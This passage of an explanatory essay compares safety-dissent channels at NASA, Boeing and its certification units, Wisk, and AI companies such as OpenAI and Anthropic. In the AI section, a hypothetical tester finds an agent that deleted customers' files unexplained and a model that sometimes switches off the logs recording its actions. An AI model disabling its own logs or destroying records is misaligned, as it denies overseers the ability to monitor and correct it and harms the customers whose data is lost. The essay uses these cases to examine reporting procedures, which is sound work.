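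A dissenter who is unhappy with the answer can appeal one level at a time, up to the NASA Administrator. Any official who overrules a lower official or rejects an appealed dissent must explain why to the person who raised the issue and to the officials above.

The joint statement would probably have helped Columbia's engineers more than the right of appeal. Ham would have had to find out who wanted the images before signing a list of agreed facts. The statement would also have recorded her belief that nothing could be done about damage, and Rocha's team could have disputed it. In his first e-mail, Rocha had already suggested several options for a damaged shuttle, such as changing its re-entry path.

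The formal dissent procedure is weaker when time is short. It calls for a "timely" review but sets no deadline, and it does not require work to stop while a dissent is pending. A centre director can ask for a faster hearing at any level, including before the Administrator. Without that request, an engineer who files just before a launch depends on someone with the power to delay it. The dissenter can at least ask in the written recommendation for work to wait until the hearing, so that a manager who goes ahead has to reject that request too.

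A dissenter also has to be willing to be identified. Members of the Debris Assessment Team told investigators that they had kept quiet partly because they feared ridicule from colleagues and managers. The handbook forbids suppression and retribution, but it is hard to prove that someone was ridiculed or was given a poor assignment as punishment. *Stifling Dissent*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reviewed dissent channels at six federal agencies. Many employees called the channels a waste of time and said they feared retaliation, though some who had used them reported none. The group found few public cases in which a dissent had changed a policy.

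NASA's older slides, by contrast, refer to numerous dissents that led to improvements. Both accounts may be accurate, because a dissent that gets a valve fixed before a test rarely becomes public, while one about policy often does. However, NASA has an interest in encouraging staff to use its procedure, and the watchdog group campaigns for stronger protections.

In July 2025, more than 280 current and former NASA employees sent interim administrator Sean Duffy a letter of formal dissent about what they called "rapid and wasteful changes" directed by the White House. Flying reports that the administration defended its priorities and dismissed the criticism. NASA's dissent procedure was poorly suited to this dispute because appeals end with the administrator, who could not overrule the White House.

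### Starliner's empty return

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station in June 2024. NASA had planned a flight of eight to 14 days but extended it to 93 after the propulsion system developed faults in orbit, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026). That summer, Boeing publicly maintained that the capsule could bring the astronauts home safely. NASA reviewed the flight data, ran ground tests, and decided to return Starliner empty. The capsule landed safely in New Mexico that September, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX mission in March 2025, according to ARY News' *Boeing Starliner test flight labeled top-level mishap by NASA*.

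Starliner's safe landing does not show that NASA was too cautious. The agency had to judge the risk before it knew the result, and a safe landing would be likely even if the chance of losing the crew had been 5%.

Suppose NASA had instead planned to bring the crew home in Starliner, and one of its engineers had objected. If she could not support the plan despite her doubts, she could ask for a Formal Dissent. She and the programme manager could probably agree on which parts had failed and what the ground tests had found, but they would disagree about whether those tests explained the faults well enough to trust the capsule with a crew. She would recommend landing it empty and bringing the astronauts home another way. If the manager refused, she could take the same written dissent to the next level and eventually to the Administrator.

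Her case would be easier to accept than Rocha's because SpaceX could carry the crew. NASA could avoid the risk of a crewed landing, though two astronauts would have to stay longer and Boeing would be somewhat embarrassed. Columbia's managers had no second spacecraft waiting, which may be one reason they were so ready to believe that nothing could be done.

A Boeing engineer with the same doubts might have been unable to use the procedure. NASA applies the handbook to outside parties only as far as their contracts or other agreements specify. If Boeing's contract did not extend the procedure to its staff, the engineer would have had to use Boeing's own channels or persuade someone at NASA to take up the objection.

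NASA set up an investigation of the flight in February 2025 and published the results a year later. Investigators found hardware failures, gaps in qualification testing, and "leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine). Republic World's *'Technical Difficulties Apparent'* (2026) adds that they described communication failures and unprofessional conduct. NASA also reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which includes the losses of Challenger and Columbia.

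Jared Isaacman, by then NASA's Administrator, wrote to staff that failures of leadership and decision-making could erode the agency's safety culture. He put some of the blame on NASA, saying that Boeing had built Starliner but NASA had accepted it and launched two people in it. Boeing replied that the report would reinforce its efforts to improve the capsule, according to NASASpaceflight (2026).

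Michael Roberto, Amy Edmondson and Richard Bohmer studied the Columbia accident and concluded that NASA's culture had made it hard for experts to dissent or share bad news. In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, Roberto (2026) writes that many of the same problems seem to have affected Starliner. The investigators' language fits his view, but communication can also break down among people who all feel free to speak. If he is right, having a dissent procedure for more than 15 years had not made dissent easy. NASA still made the cautious choice about the crew's return, so the difficulties did not determine every decision.

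### Reporting without a public name

The best-known confidential channel in US aviation is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, funds it and NASA runs it. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and anyone else can use it to report a danger, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). Because reports go to NASA, a pilot who descended to the wrong altitude does not have to report the mistake to the agency that enforces the rules.

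The FAA also offers limited immunity to people who report incidents. According to Flying, someone who reports within 10 days can avoid FAA penalties for a minor violation. This gives people a reason to report their own mistakes, which investigators might otherwise never learn about.

The immunity is less useful to an engineer who finds a fault in someone else's design. She has probably broken no aviation rule, so she has no FAA penalty to escape, and the immunity does not stop her employer from dismissing her. NASA says the analysts who would read her report have more than 175,000 hours of flight time between them, and that its staff have research experience in subjects such as fatigue and the design of cockpit controls. They use the reports to identify weaknesses in the aviation system and to support research and recommendations. But NASA cannot ground an aircraft, and if it takes many reports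 to reveal a weakness, that may be too late for the first person who noticed it.

Aircraft manufacturers must also run their own reporting systems. A law signed in December 2020 directed the FAA to require a *safety management system* at companies approved to both design and build an aircraft. Such a system is a set of procedures for finding hazards, judging how serious they are, and checking that the company's precautions work. According to FAA slides on the law, it must let employees report confidentially and protect them from punishment for doing so. The FAA published its final rule in April 2024 (Federal Register, 2024).

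Under part 5 of the federal aviation regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, employees must be able to report hazards and propose solutions "without concern of reprisal for reporting". Companies must also have a process for investigating reports that they may have broken a safety standard. The FAA's *Significant Part 5 Changes* describes two further duties. A company's code of ethics must make safety the company's highest priority and apply to executives as well as other staff. A company that identifies a hazard in the environment where its products operate must also tell any connected organisation that it believes could reduce the risk.

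Manufacturers have been phasing these systems in. Slides from FAA (2024) show a sample plan in which a company marks each requirement as complete or estimates a completion date. The FAA checks compliance against the regulation rather than the plan. An employee should therefore check that her company's confidential channel is already working before she relies on it.

If Hanna reported a flight-control fault through such a channel six days before the aircraft was due for delivery, the airline could receive the aircraft before anyone answered her. The clause on employee reports sets no deadline for an answer and doesn't require the delivery to be held.

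She could send a signed objection to the person who approves the delivery and also file the confidential report, so that a second office knows about the fault. But the signed objection would reveal who wrote the report, so before objecting openly, she should decide whether she needs confidentiality.

Employees of private spaceflight companies may have neither procedure. A spacecraft does not need the design and production approvals that bring a manufacturer under the 2024 rule, and NASA's dissent procedure applies to a company only through an agreement with NASA. A company that flies its own passengers on its own rocket may have no such agreement. It can copy NASA's procedure voluntarily, but an engineer there needs to find out before the launch campaign whether it has done so, and who would have to respond to her dissent.

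## Internal warnings and delivery schedules at Boeing

Under *delegated certification*, a manufacturer's own employees make compliance findings for the aviation regulator. Some Boeing employees check designs and finished aircraft on behalf of the FAA, and they can hold up a delivery by refusing to sign. The engineers who worried about Challenger and Columbia had no such power. It can give a safety objection immediate effect, but managers also know whose signature they need when a delivery is late.

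The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives a detailed public account of internal warnings and delivery schedules at Boeing. It followed an 18-month investigation of two crashes that killed 346 people. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and the e-mails and test records they quote are stronger evidence than their judgments about what Boeing's leaders cared about.

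### Employees who sign for the regulator

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. It delegates because its staff is limited and a manufacturer's engineers usually know a new system better than any official does. Regulators in other countries delegate for the same reasons. Under the current programme, which began in 2005, the FAA delegates its authority to a company, and a unit of the company's employees does the work.

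For a new design, the FAA decides which certification tasks to keep and which to delegate. The manufacturer runs tests and analyses to show that the design meets each rule. For delegated tasks, a member of the unit judges whether the evidence is good enough. The FAA reviews the unit's work, concentrating on the greatest risks, and issues a *type certificate* for the design. Each finished aircraft also needs its own *airworthiness certificate*, and unit members can carry out inspections for it.

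The FAA meant to delegate routine, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety for itself. On the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 tasks (32%) to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). In a later survey of the FAA's certification staff, 54% said the agency did not delegate such work appropriately.

Unit members remain Boeing employees, paid by the company whose aircraft they judge. They lack the independent funding that the Columbia investigators recommended for NASA's technical authority. In November 2011, the Department of Transportation's inspector general warned that the programme had significantly reduced the FAA's role in approving the people who work on the agency's behalf.

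Suppose Hanna is a unit member at an aircraft manufacturer, and the test results for a flight-control computer don't settle whether it meets a rule. The company has to show that the computer complies, so she should refuse to sign, and she doesn't have to prove that the aircraft would crash. This burden of proof would have helped Boisjoly and his colleagues when they opposed the Challenger launch in 1986. But Hanna may also be one of the company's technical specialists on the same aircraft, and her colleagues are waiting for her signature.

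The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several cases in which unit members did not pass important safety information to the FAA because no rule required them to. Some of these members had raised the same issues inside Boeing. An employee who told a unit member about a fault therefore could not assume that the FAA would hear of it.

### Pressure on unit members

In August 2020, the FAA (2020) proposed penalties of $1.25 million against Boeing over the treatment of unit members at its South Carolina plant. According to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020), the agency alleged that managers pressed members to inspect an aircraft that was not yet eligible for inspection, harassed them to work faster and threatened to replace them. It also alleged that after one manager in the unit filed a report of undue pressure, Boeing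 refused to interview that person for a promotion, although the FAA considered them highly qualified.

The promotion case shows why such pressure can be hard to detect. A unit member who has seen a manager report pressure and then miss a promotion can feel pressured without being threatened. Boeing could also have had another reason for passing over the manager, which an investigator would have to rule out.

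Boeing later agreed to pay $6.6 million in FAA penalties, partly to settle two undue-pressure cases. At the same time, the FAA announced that the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 would let it impose larger penalties on manufacturers that put undue pressure on unit members. Larger penalties give a company more reason to restrain its managers, but the FAA must first find out about the pressure, and often only the unit member and the manager know of it.

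Some people in the unit took the company's side without being pressured. Before the MAX crashes, the FAA had investigated Boeing over a series of production and compliance problems and found that employees who were supposed to represent the agency were representing Boeing's interests instead. Under a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two most senior people in the unit would not advocate for the company.

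Boeing surveyed the unit that November, at the height of the MAX's certification. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. More than 520 members took part. Of those who answered, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of that group reported it more than once. If all 520 answered the question, about 200 people believed they had been pressured, about 160 of them more than once.

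When asked about the 39% at a 2019 hearing, Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, pointed out that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. John Hamilton, the chief engineer, said that Boeing regularly trained managers in how to treat unit members, and that the FAA had audited Boeing's response and agreed with it. These answers concern the reporting process, but a unit member can understand that process and still be under pressure.

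The survey recorded only what people perceived, and in their comments they mentioned heavy workloads and confusion between their two roles as well as schedule pressure. Having too many inspections to finish by Friday is a different problem from having a manager who demands a signature. The percentages also don't measure how many people approved something they should have rejected.

### Early warnings about the 737 MAX's software

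Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

MCAS was supposed to act when the aircraft's nose was too high. It relied on an *angle-of-attack sensor*, which measures the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. According to a fact sheet from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), one sensor failed on each flight and wrongly indicated a high angle. Every MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one, so it could not compare their readings.

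Boeing employees had warned about this kind of failure years earlier. In 2012, a company test pilot found that a pilot who reacted too slowly to an unwanted activation of MCAS could face a "catastrophic" outcome. Boeing did not tell the FAA, its customers or MAX pilots about the result, because it believed federal rules did not require it to.

In June 2016, Boeing engineers asked what would happen if MCAS received false data from an angle-of-attack sensor, and whether pilots would struggle if the software activated repeatedly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that colleagues largely dismissed these concerns or did not deal with them adequately. Of the warnings the committee's staff describe, these were the closest to the cause of the crashes. The engineers raised them nine months before the FAA certified the design and more than two years before the first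 crash.

Boeing redesigned MCAS in 2016 to give it more power over the aircraft. The company later acknowledged to the FAA that it had run several tests before that change and had not repeated them afterward. The engineers' questions would have been a good reason to repeat them. If the engineers had also asked Boeing to withhold the design from certification until it had completed a test with a failed sensor, a manager would have had to agree or refuse.

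Unit members may not have been able to reject MCAS under the rules. The committee's fact sheet describes the software's reliance on one sensor as contrary to an FAA requirement. But after the first crash, FAA staff drafted a review, which they never finished, that found Boeing's handling of MCAS complied with the regulations, including what it had told the agency. If the draft was right, unit members could have done their jobs correctly and still approved the software that caused both crashes.

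### The airspeed system Boeing left out

Another Boeing engineer had argued for *synthetic airspeed*, a backup way to estimate an aircraft's speed. Airliners normally calculate airspeed from air pressure, measured partly through small tubes on the nose. If those instruments fail, a synthetic system can estimate airspeed from ground speed measured by satellite, angle of attack, wind and other data. Boeing's 787 already had such a system.

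Two pressures worked against adding it to the MAX. One was the schedule. In 2012, managers had installed clocks in the programme leaders' conference room to count down to milestones such as the first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the clocks were "an excitement generator" but acknowledged that they were also about keeping to the schedule.

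Training was another source of pressure, because Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator time. In February 2013, a Boeing technical pilot wrote that making synthetic airspeed standard would probably jeopardise that goal, since it would change an emergency checklist that pilots had to memorise.

In March 2014, an internal Boeing document nevertheless recommended the system for both versions of the 737 at the next suitable software update. The engineer says that he or his colleagues raised it with managers three times, and that managers rejected it because of cost and training. He also claims a manager told him in 2015 that people would have to die before Boeing changed anything. Leverkuhn said he had not heard of the proposal until newspapers reported it. He added that Boeing sometimes turned down changes because of cost or schedule,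 or because the aircraft did not need them.

The engineer and his colleagues argued for synthetic airspeed years before the crashes, but he filed his internal complaint about how Boeing had handled the proposal after them. Newspapers reported on the complaint in October 2019. In it he wrote that he feared retaliation and that Boeing suppressed criticism of its policies, especially after fatal accidents. His June 2020 letter to the Senate contains the remark about people having to die. The 2013 e-mail and the 2014 document support his account of the proposal, but his word is the only evidence for the remark.

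Synthetic airspeed was only indirectly connected to the crashes. It would have used angle-of-attack data, so suddenly losing the synthetic reading might have helped the Lion Air pilots realise that a sensor had failed, but it would not have stopped MCAS from acting on the false data. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots diagnosed the problem correctly without it and still could not save the aircraft. The proposal is better evidence of how Boeing weighed safety features against training costs than of a missed chance to prevent either crash.

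### Ed Pierson's request to stop the factory

Ed Pierson, a retired naval officer who had commanded a squadron, was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX. In the summer of 2018, Boeing was raising production from 47 aircraft a month to 52, and suppliers could not keep up. Parts arrived late, so workers had to install them out of the normal order, often after weeks of overtime.

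On June 9, he e-mailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme. He wrote that 38 unfinished aircraft were standing outside the factory and that the workforce was exhausted. He believed that fatigue and schedule pressure were leading employees to bypass procedures, and that they might unknowingly build hazards into aircraft. He asked Campbell to shut the production line temporarily so that workers could finish the aircraft outside before returning to those inside. He added that for the first time in his life he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing airplane.

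In his e-mail, Pierson raised a strong safety objection and made a clear request to Campbell, who could grant it. Campbell agreed with the concern but did not answer the request. He replied the next morning that quality came before schedule and that he was trying to make sure people took time off.

Pierson got a meeting more than five weeks later, after sending another e-mail. He testified that when he said the military would stop work in such conditions, Campbell replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Pierson wrote again the next day, and Campbell answered that he was already taking action but did not say what action. Pierson retired early that August.

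A pause in production would have been expensive. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX. At 52 aircraft a month, that is $624 million to $780 million a month, although Boeing would have received much of it later. In September, *The Seattle Times* reported that some teams at Renton had also asked about stopping the line. Managers told them it was impossible because of the effect on suppliers, airlines and the share price. The newspaper also reported that the factory's backlog had grown from about 26,600 unfinished tasks to about 31,000 in roughly a week.

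After the Lion Air crash, Pierson tried several times to reach Boeing's lead investigator and then wrote to Muilenburg. A company lawyer called him in January 2019. In February, he sent a detailed account to Boeing's general counsel and then wrote to every member of the board, asking the directors to share his concerns with accident investigators and the FAA. The board did not reply. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed less than three weeks after he wrote to the directors.

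Pierson and his lawyers then wrote three letters to the FAA, three to the National Transportation Safety Board and one to the transportation secretary. He testified to Congress in December 2019. By March 2020, the FAA had interviewed him for three hours and spoken to more than a dozen employees at the factory. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that the interview took five months to arrange and followed public pressure from members of Congress.

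Muilenburg told Congress that Boeing had examined Pierson's concerns, added quality checks and reported back to him. Pierson denies that anyone reported back. Muilenburg also said that Boeing had not reduced production when Pierson first raised his concerns, and that competitive pressure never took priority over safety. Boeing suspended MAX production in January 2020, after regulators had grounded the aircraft and about 400 undelivered planes had gone into storage.

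The committee's staff found no evidence that the production problems Pierson identified had contributed to either crash. He had not worked on the aircraft's design and did not know about the faults in MCAS. He did not claim to know that a factory error had brought down the Lion Air aircraft, but he thought investigators should check. If Boeing had stopped the line in June 2018 and fixed everything on his list, MCAS would still have relied on one sensor. His warning could still have been right, because the production problems could have been dangerous without causing either crash.

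### The door plug and the $3.1 million fine

A production error did cause an accident on January 5, 2024. A *door plug*, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators found that four essential bolts were missing, according to HotNews.ro's *Boeing a plătit o amendă de 3,1 milioane de dolari*, a Romanian report based on Reuters. This accident was much closer to what Pierson had feared than the two crashes were, but it happened more than five years after his e-mail and does not prove he was right about the aircraft he saw in 2018.

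The FAA then examined Boeing's production between September 2023 and February 2024. It found hundreds of quality-system violations at the Renton factory and at a Kansas plant run by Boeing supplier Spirit AeroSystems. Boeing had also sought airworthiness certificates for two aircraft that were not fit to fly. In September 2025, the agency proposed fines totalling $3,139,319.

One finding was that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the delegated certification unit to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. The FAA treated this as interference with the independence of safety officials.

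The unit member's finding was correct, but it came under attack because an aircraft was due for delivery. This happened about three years after Congress allowed larger penalties for such pressure. The case shows that neither the threat of larger fines nor Boeing's training for managers had ended the pressure, though a single case cannot show whether it had become more or less common since the 2016 survey.

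Boeing said it was reviewing the proposed fines. It pointed to a safety and quality plan it had put in place the year before under FAA oversight (Michigan Public, 2025). It also said it was continuing to strengthen its safety culture and improve quality and accountability (Claims Journal, *FAA Proposes to Fine Boeing $3.1M Over Widespread Safety Violations*, 2025).

Boeing paid the full US$3.1 million fine in January 2026, but the public did not learn of the payment for about eight months. The FAA confirmed it to Reuters on September 2, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). Ryan (2026), in *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*, also pointed out the delay.

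Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led an earlier investigation of Boeing, told Reuters that the company could easily absorb such fines and that they did not deter dangerous conduct. At Moody's old estimate of $12 million to $15 million in profit per aircraft, the whole fine was about a quarter of Boeing's profit on one MAX. But the FAA said it had used its maximum legal authority, so a much larger fine would probably have required Congress to change the law.

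The FAA's limit on production probably cost Boeing far more, which gives managers who want to deliver more aircraft good reason to fear such a limit. After the door-plug accident, the agency capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and did not lift the cap until October 2025. If the cap kept Boeing just one aircraft a month below the rate it could otherwise have reached, it would have held back $144 million to $180 million a year, using the same estimate of profit per aircraft.

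The FAA had also restricted Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for its own aircraft. In July 2026, the agency announced that Boeing could again issue them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, HotNews.ro reports. The FAA had spent months reviewing data that it said showed consistent production quality. Boeing employees therefore make more of the final decisions again. This may be reasonable if quality has improved, but the FAA will again depend on those employees to refuse a certificate when an aircraft is not ready.

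### The lawsuit against Wisk Aero

In mid-2026, Briahna O'Neill, a former software manager at Boeing's subsidiary Wisk Aero, sued both companies in California for retaliation, discrimination and wrongful termination. Wisk is developing an electric air taxi to fly four people up to 90 miles without a pilot on board, and the aircraft has not yet carried passengers. O'Neill claims that Wisk dismissed her for reporting that executives were cutting tests of flight-critical software. No court has ruled on her claims. *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit* (Popa, 2026) and The Spokesman-Review's *Wisk, Boeing’s air taxi firm, rushed software testing, ex-employee claims* describe the suit.

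O'Neill's team had to connect Wisk's ground-control software with the software that flies the aircraft. She says that in autumn 2024 they found the flight software so disorganised that they might be unable to complete the testing the FAA required. She asked for more time. According to the lawsuit, Wisk's leaders repeatedly told her that the first flight could not be postponed. Messages seen by *The Seattle Times* show a vice president proposing two shifts and weekend work to meet the original date.

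She filed an internal safety report in February 2025, saying that the flight software did not comply with the FAA's testing requirements. In a second report in March, she alleged that leaders had decided to reduce testing to meet the date of the first flight. Wisk dismissed her less than two weeks later. She says her manager told her she was dismissed for creating an "environment that hinders collaboration" and for causing inefficiencies and programme delays.

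Some colleagues protested to Wisk's executives, defending her leadership and warning that her dismissal would discourage others from raising safety concerns. A senior engineer wrote to Brian Yutko, then Wisk's chief executive, that the software was "in a terrible state" and that, even if the hardware was on track for the first flight, the software was not. Another employee drafted a letter asking management to welcome challenges and to listen to everyone about safety. Boeing declined to comment on the litigation, and Wisk did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

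The messages support O'Neill's claim that the software was in trouble, since they show that at least one senior engineer agreed with her. They are weaker evidence of why Wisk dismissed her. The short gap between her second report and her dismissal is consistent with retaliation, but a manager could also have been dissatisfied with her work for months. The complaint about delays is particularly hard to interpret. It may be a legitimate criticism if it refers to poor planning, but if it refers to the extra time she wanted for testing, the company was counting her safety objection against her.

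Wisk's aircraft made its first flight in December 2025, and the company called it a success. Like Starliner's safe landing, the flight does not show whether the earlier doubts were justified. Wisk hopes to get FAA certification by the end of the decade. To do so, it must show that the software meets the testing requirements O'Neill cited in her first report.

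## Using the internal reporting channels of an AI company

An engineer who wants to stop an AI company from releasing a model has to use procedures that the company wrote and can change. Unlike Boeing, AI companies have no employees who sign certificates on a regulator's behalf. California requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel but leaves much of the design to them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published their reporting policies, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published only fragments of theirs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card by a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collects what the companies had disclosed by June 3, 2026. In the table below, "not public" means that outsiders cannot read the details, although employees may be able to.

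| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, contractors and others who provide services | Staff and board members, and apparently research partners | Google employees and extended workforce | People covered by an internal policy | xAI employees |
| Subjects | Misconduct and any AI safety concern | Breaches of its scaling policy | Concerns under Google's code of conduct | Concerns under its code of conduct; AI risk procedure in preparation | Not public |
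| Recipient | Manager, Compliance team or Integrity Line, among others | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | Several channels named in the code | Channels named in the code; Chief AI Officer and others under the planned procedure | Not public |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes | Unclear | Yes, under the planned procedure | Not public |
| Deadline for an answer | 30 days for an update on misconduct; none for AI safety | None | Not public | Not public | Not public |
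| Appeal | None stated | None stated | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Promise against retaliation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to its 2025 survey answers |
| Published statistics | None | None | None | None | None |

### Two kinds of report at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or endangering people at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that a model or product could harm customers, other people or society. Few whistleblower laws cover such a broad range of concerns. If Hanna worked at OpenAI, her three unexplained file deletions would count as an AI safety concern, even though nobody had broken a rule.

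OpenAI handles reports of misconduct and reports about AI safety differently. After a report of misconduct, it aims to reply within two business days. An investigator then gathers documents and interviews people, and the employee should get an update within 30 days. After a report about AI safety, the Compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Compliance can leave the decision with those people or take the issue to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal group that reviews the risks of models) or a committee of the board. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. Compliance tells the employee when the review has ended, but the policy sets no deadline for it.

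The review therefore examines how managers reached a decision more than whether they were right. If the launch manager had read Hanna's note, consulted the head of safety testing and decided to release the agent anyway, Compliance could reasonably close the case, since its staff are unlikely to understand the agent better than its engineers do. The review would be more useful when an objection has not reached senior enough managers, as happened with the engineers' objection before Challenger's launch. OpenAI's procedure could catch such a failure if someone used it in time.

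Some facts fit the categories of both AI safety concern and misconduct. OpenAI lists a failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks from its models, as an AI safety concern, and it treats an intentional violation of a safety policy as misconduct. If Hanna had good reason to believe that a manager had knowingly skipped a required test, she could report misconduct and get an investigator. But three odd test results would not justify accusing a colleague of misconduct.

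She could report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which lets Compliance send her questions without learning who she is. OpenAI says it cannot see the technical data that might identify her. The company also forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management." Some exclusion like this is necessary, because otherwise nobody who had reported a concern could receive a bad review. But the exclusion also gives a manager who wants to punish someone an obvious explanation. Wisk allegedly told Briahna O'Neill that she had hindered collaboration, which a company could easily describe as feedback on her performance.

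The promise may not be enforceable in court either. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, warns in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that US technology companies usually employ people at will, so they can dismiss staff without giving a reason, and that an internal policy does not normally override this. Hanna would need a statute that protects her report, in addition to the company's promise.

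### Reporting a breach of Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic's published channel is narrower, covering suspected breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Staff can report anonymously or by name, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, or to at least one executive who does not answer to that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to update the board quarterly on all reports. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly.

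Anthropic describes the procedure in more detail in a separate document. When the company first published it, AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) pointed out that other kinds of misconduct were covered by policies that were still private. At that time, complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer went to Anthropic's president. In its current scaling policy, Anthropic promises that at least one board member will receive such complaints. This is an improvement only if that board member is not also one of the officer's fellow executives.

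Hanna's deletions would probably fall outside this channel. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risks" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and an agent losing customers' records is not one of them. She would have to go to her manager or use one of the private policies.

Hanna would have a stronger case if the company had dropped a safeguard it had publicly described. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and describe its precautions. It promises either to keep to those precautions or to report noteworthy changes. If Hanna knew that Anthropic had abandoned a precaution without reporting it, she could cite the promise much as an aircraft engineer cites a certification requirement. She might also be able to check the full text, because Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees.

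### Who can delay a model's release

Suppose Hanna finds a more serious fault in a new model that is still due for release on Tuesday. The model sometimes switches off the logs that record its actions, and the company's risk assessment assumes those logs are complete.

The tester would start with the safety team and the launch manager. The safety team can repeat her tests and correct the risk assessment, but neither company's published policy gives testers a veto. The launch manager can postpone the release, but he also has to meet the date that the revenue forecast depends on.

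The next channel is the Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI or the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the group, so it can delay a release only if they accept its advice. The Future of Life Institute recommends taking away their power to overrule it. Anthropic's officer has more authority because the job includes approving relevant releases. The officer's published duties do not include a revenue target, but the officer in December 2025, Jared Kaplan, was one of the company's founders.

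The chief executive can delay any release but is also responsible for the company's revenue. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a planned release can go ahead. The policy does not cover what happens if they disagree. They receive employees' comments on each Risk Report and must afterwards pass them to the board, so a written objection from Hanna could reach the directors without her bypassing anyone. But Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not before every release, so the directors might read her comment long after customers had the model.

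The board is the last internal check. OpenAI said in 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Under the reporting policy, however, Compliance decides whether Hanna's concern goes to the committee, and AIWI found no direct route for an employee who disagrees with the outcome.

Anthropic normally informs its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust after the chief executive and the officer have approved a Risk Report. The trust is a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company who choose some of its directors. The board and the trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that its models add little to dangers that other companies' models already create. If Anthropic argued instead that the faulty logs posed little danger, the chief executive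 and the officer could approve the report without them.

Less is known about the other companies. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. Meta's planned procedure would send every report about AI risk to its Chief AI Officer, among others, although that executive is also responsible for producing the models. The institute found no procedure at xAI linking dangerous test results to release decisions.

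None of these arrangements is as independent as the technical authority that investigators recommended for NASA after Columbia. Anthropic's officer comes closest in formal power but makes the final decision jointly with the chief executive.

### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

A board can also use its power and fail. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They were directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI's business, so they had no duty to maximise the business's profits. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples.

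Helen Toner, one of the four OpenAI directors who voted to remove Sam Altman, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She said this left directors unable to judge how well those processes worked.

In a letter to Altman, the US legislators Warren and Trahan say that Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft first denied this, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee and the press drew attention to the test. Directors who hear about safety reviews only from the chief executive may not find out that the company has skipped one.

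Employees helped to reverse Altman's dismissal. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. He was back within a week, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. Many employees admired Altman and had money at stake in a pending sale of staff shares, and the directors had given them almost no reasons for dismissing him.

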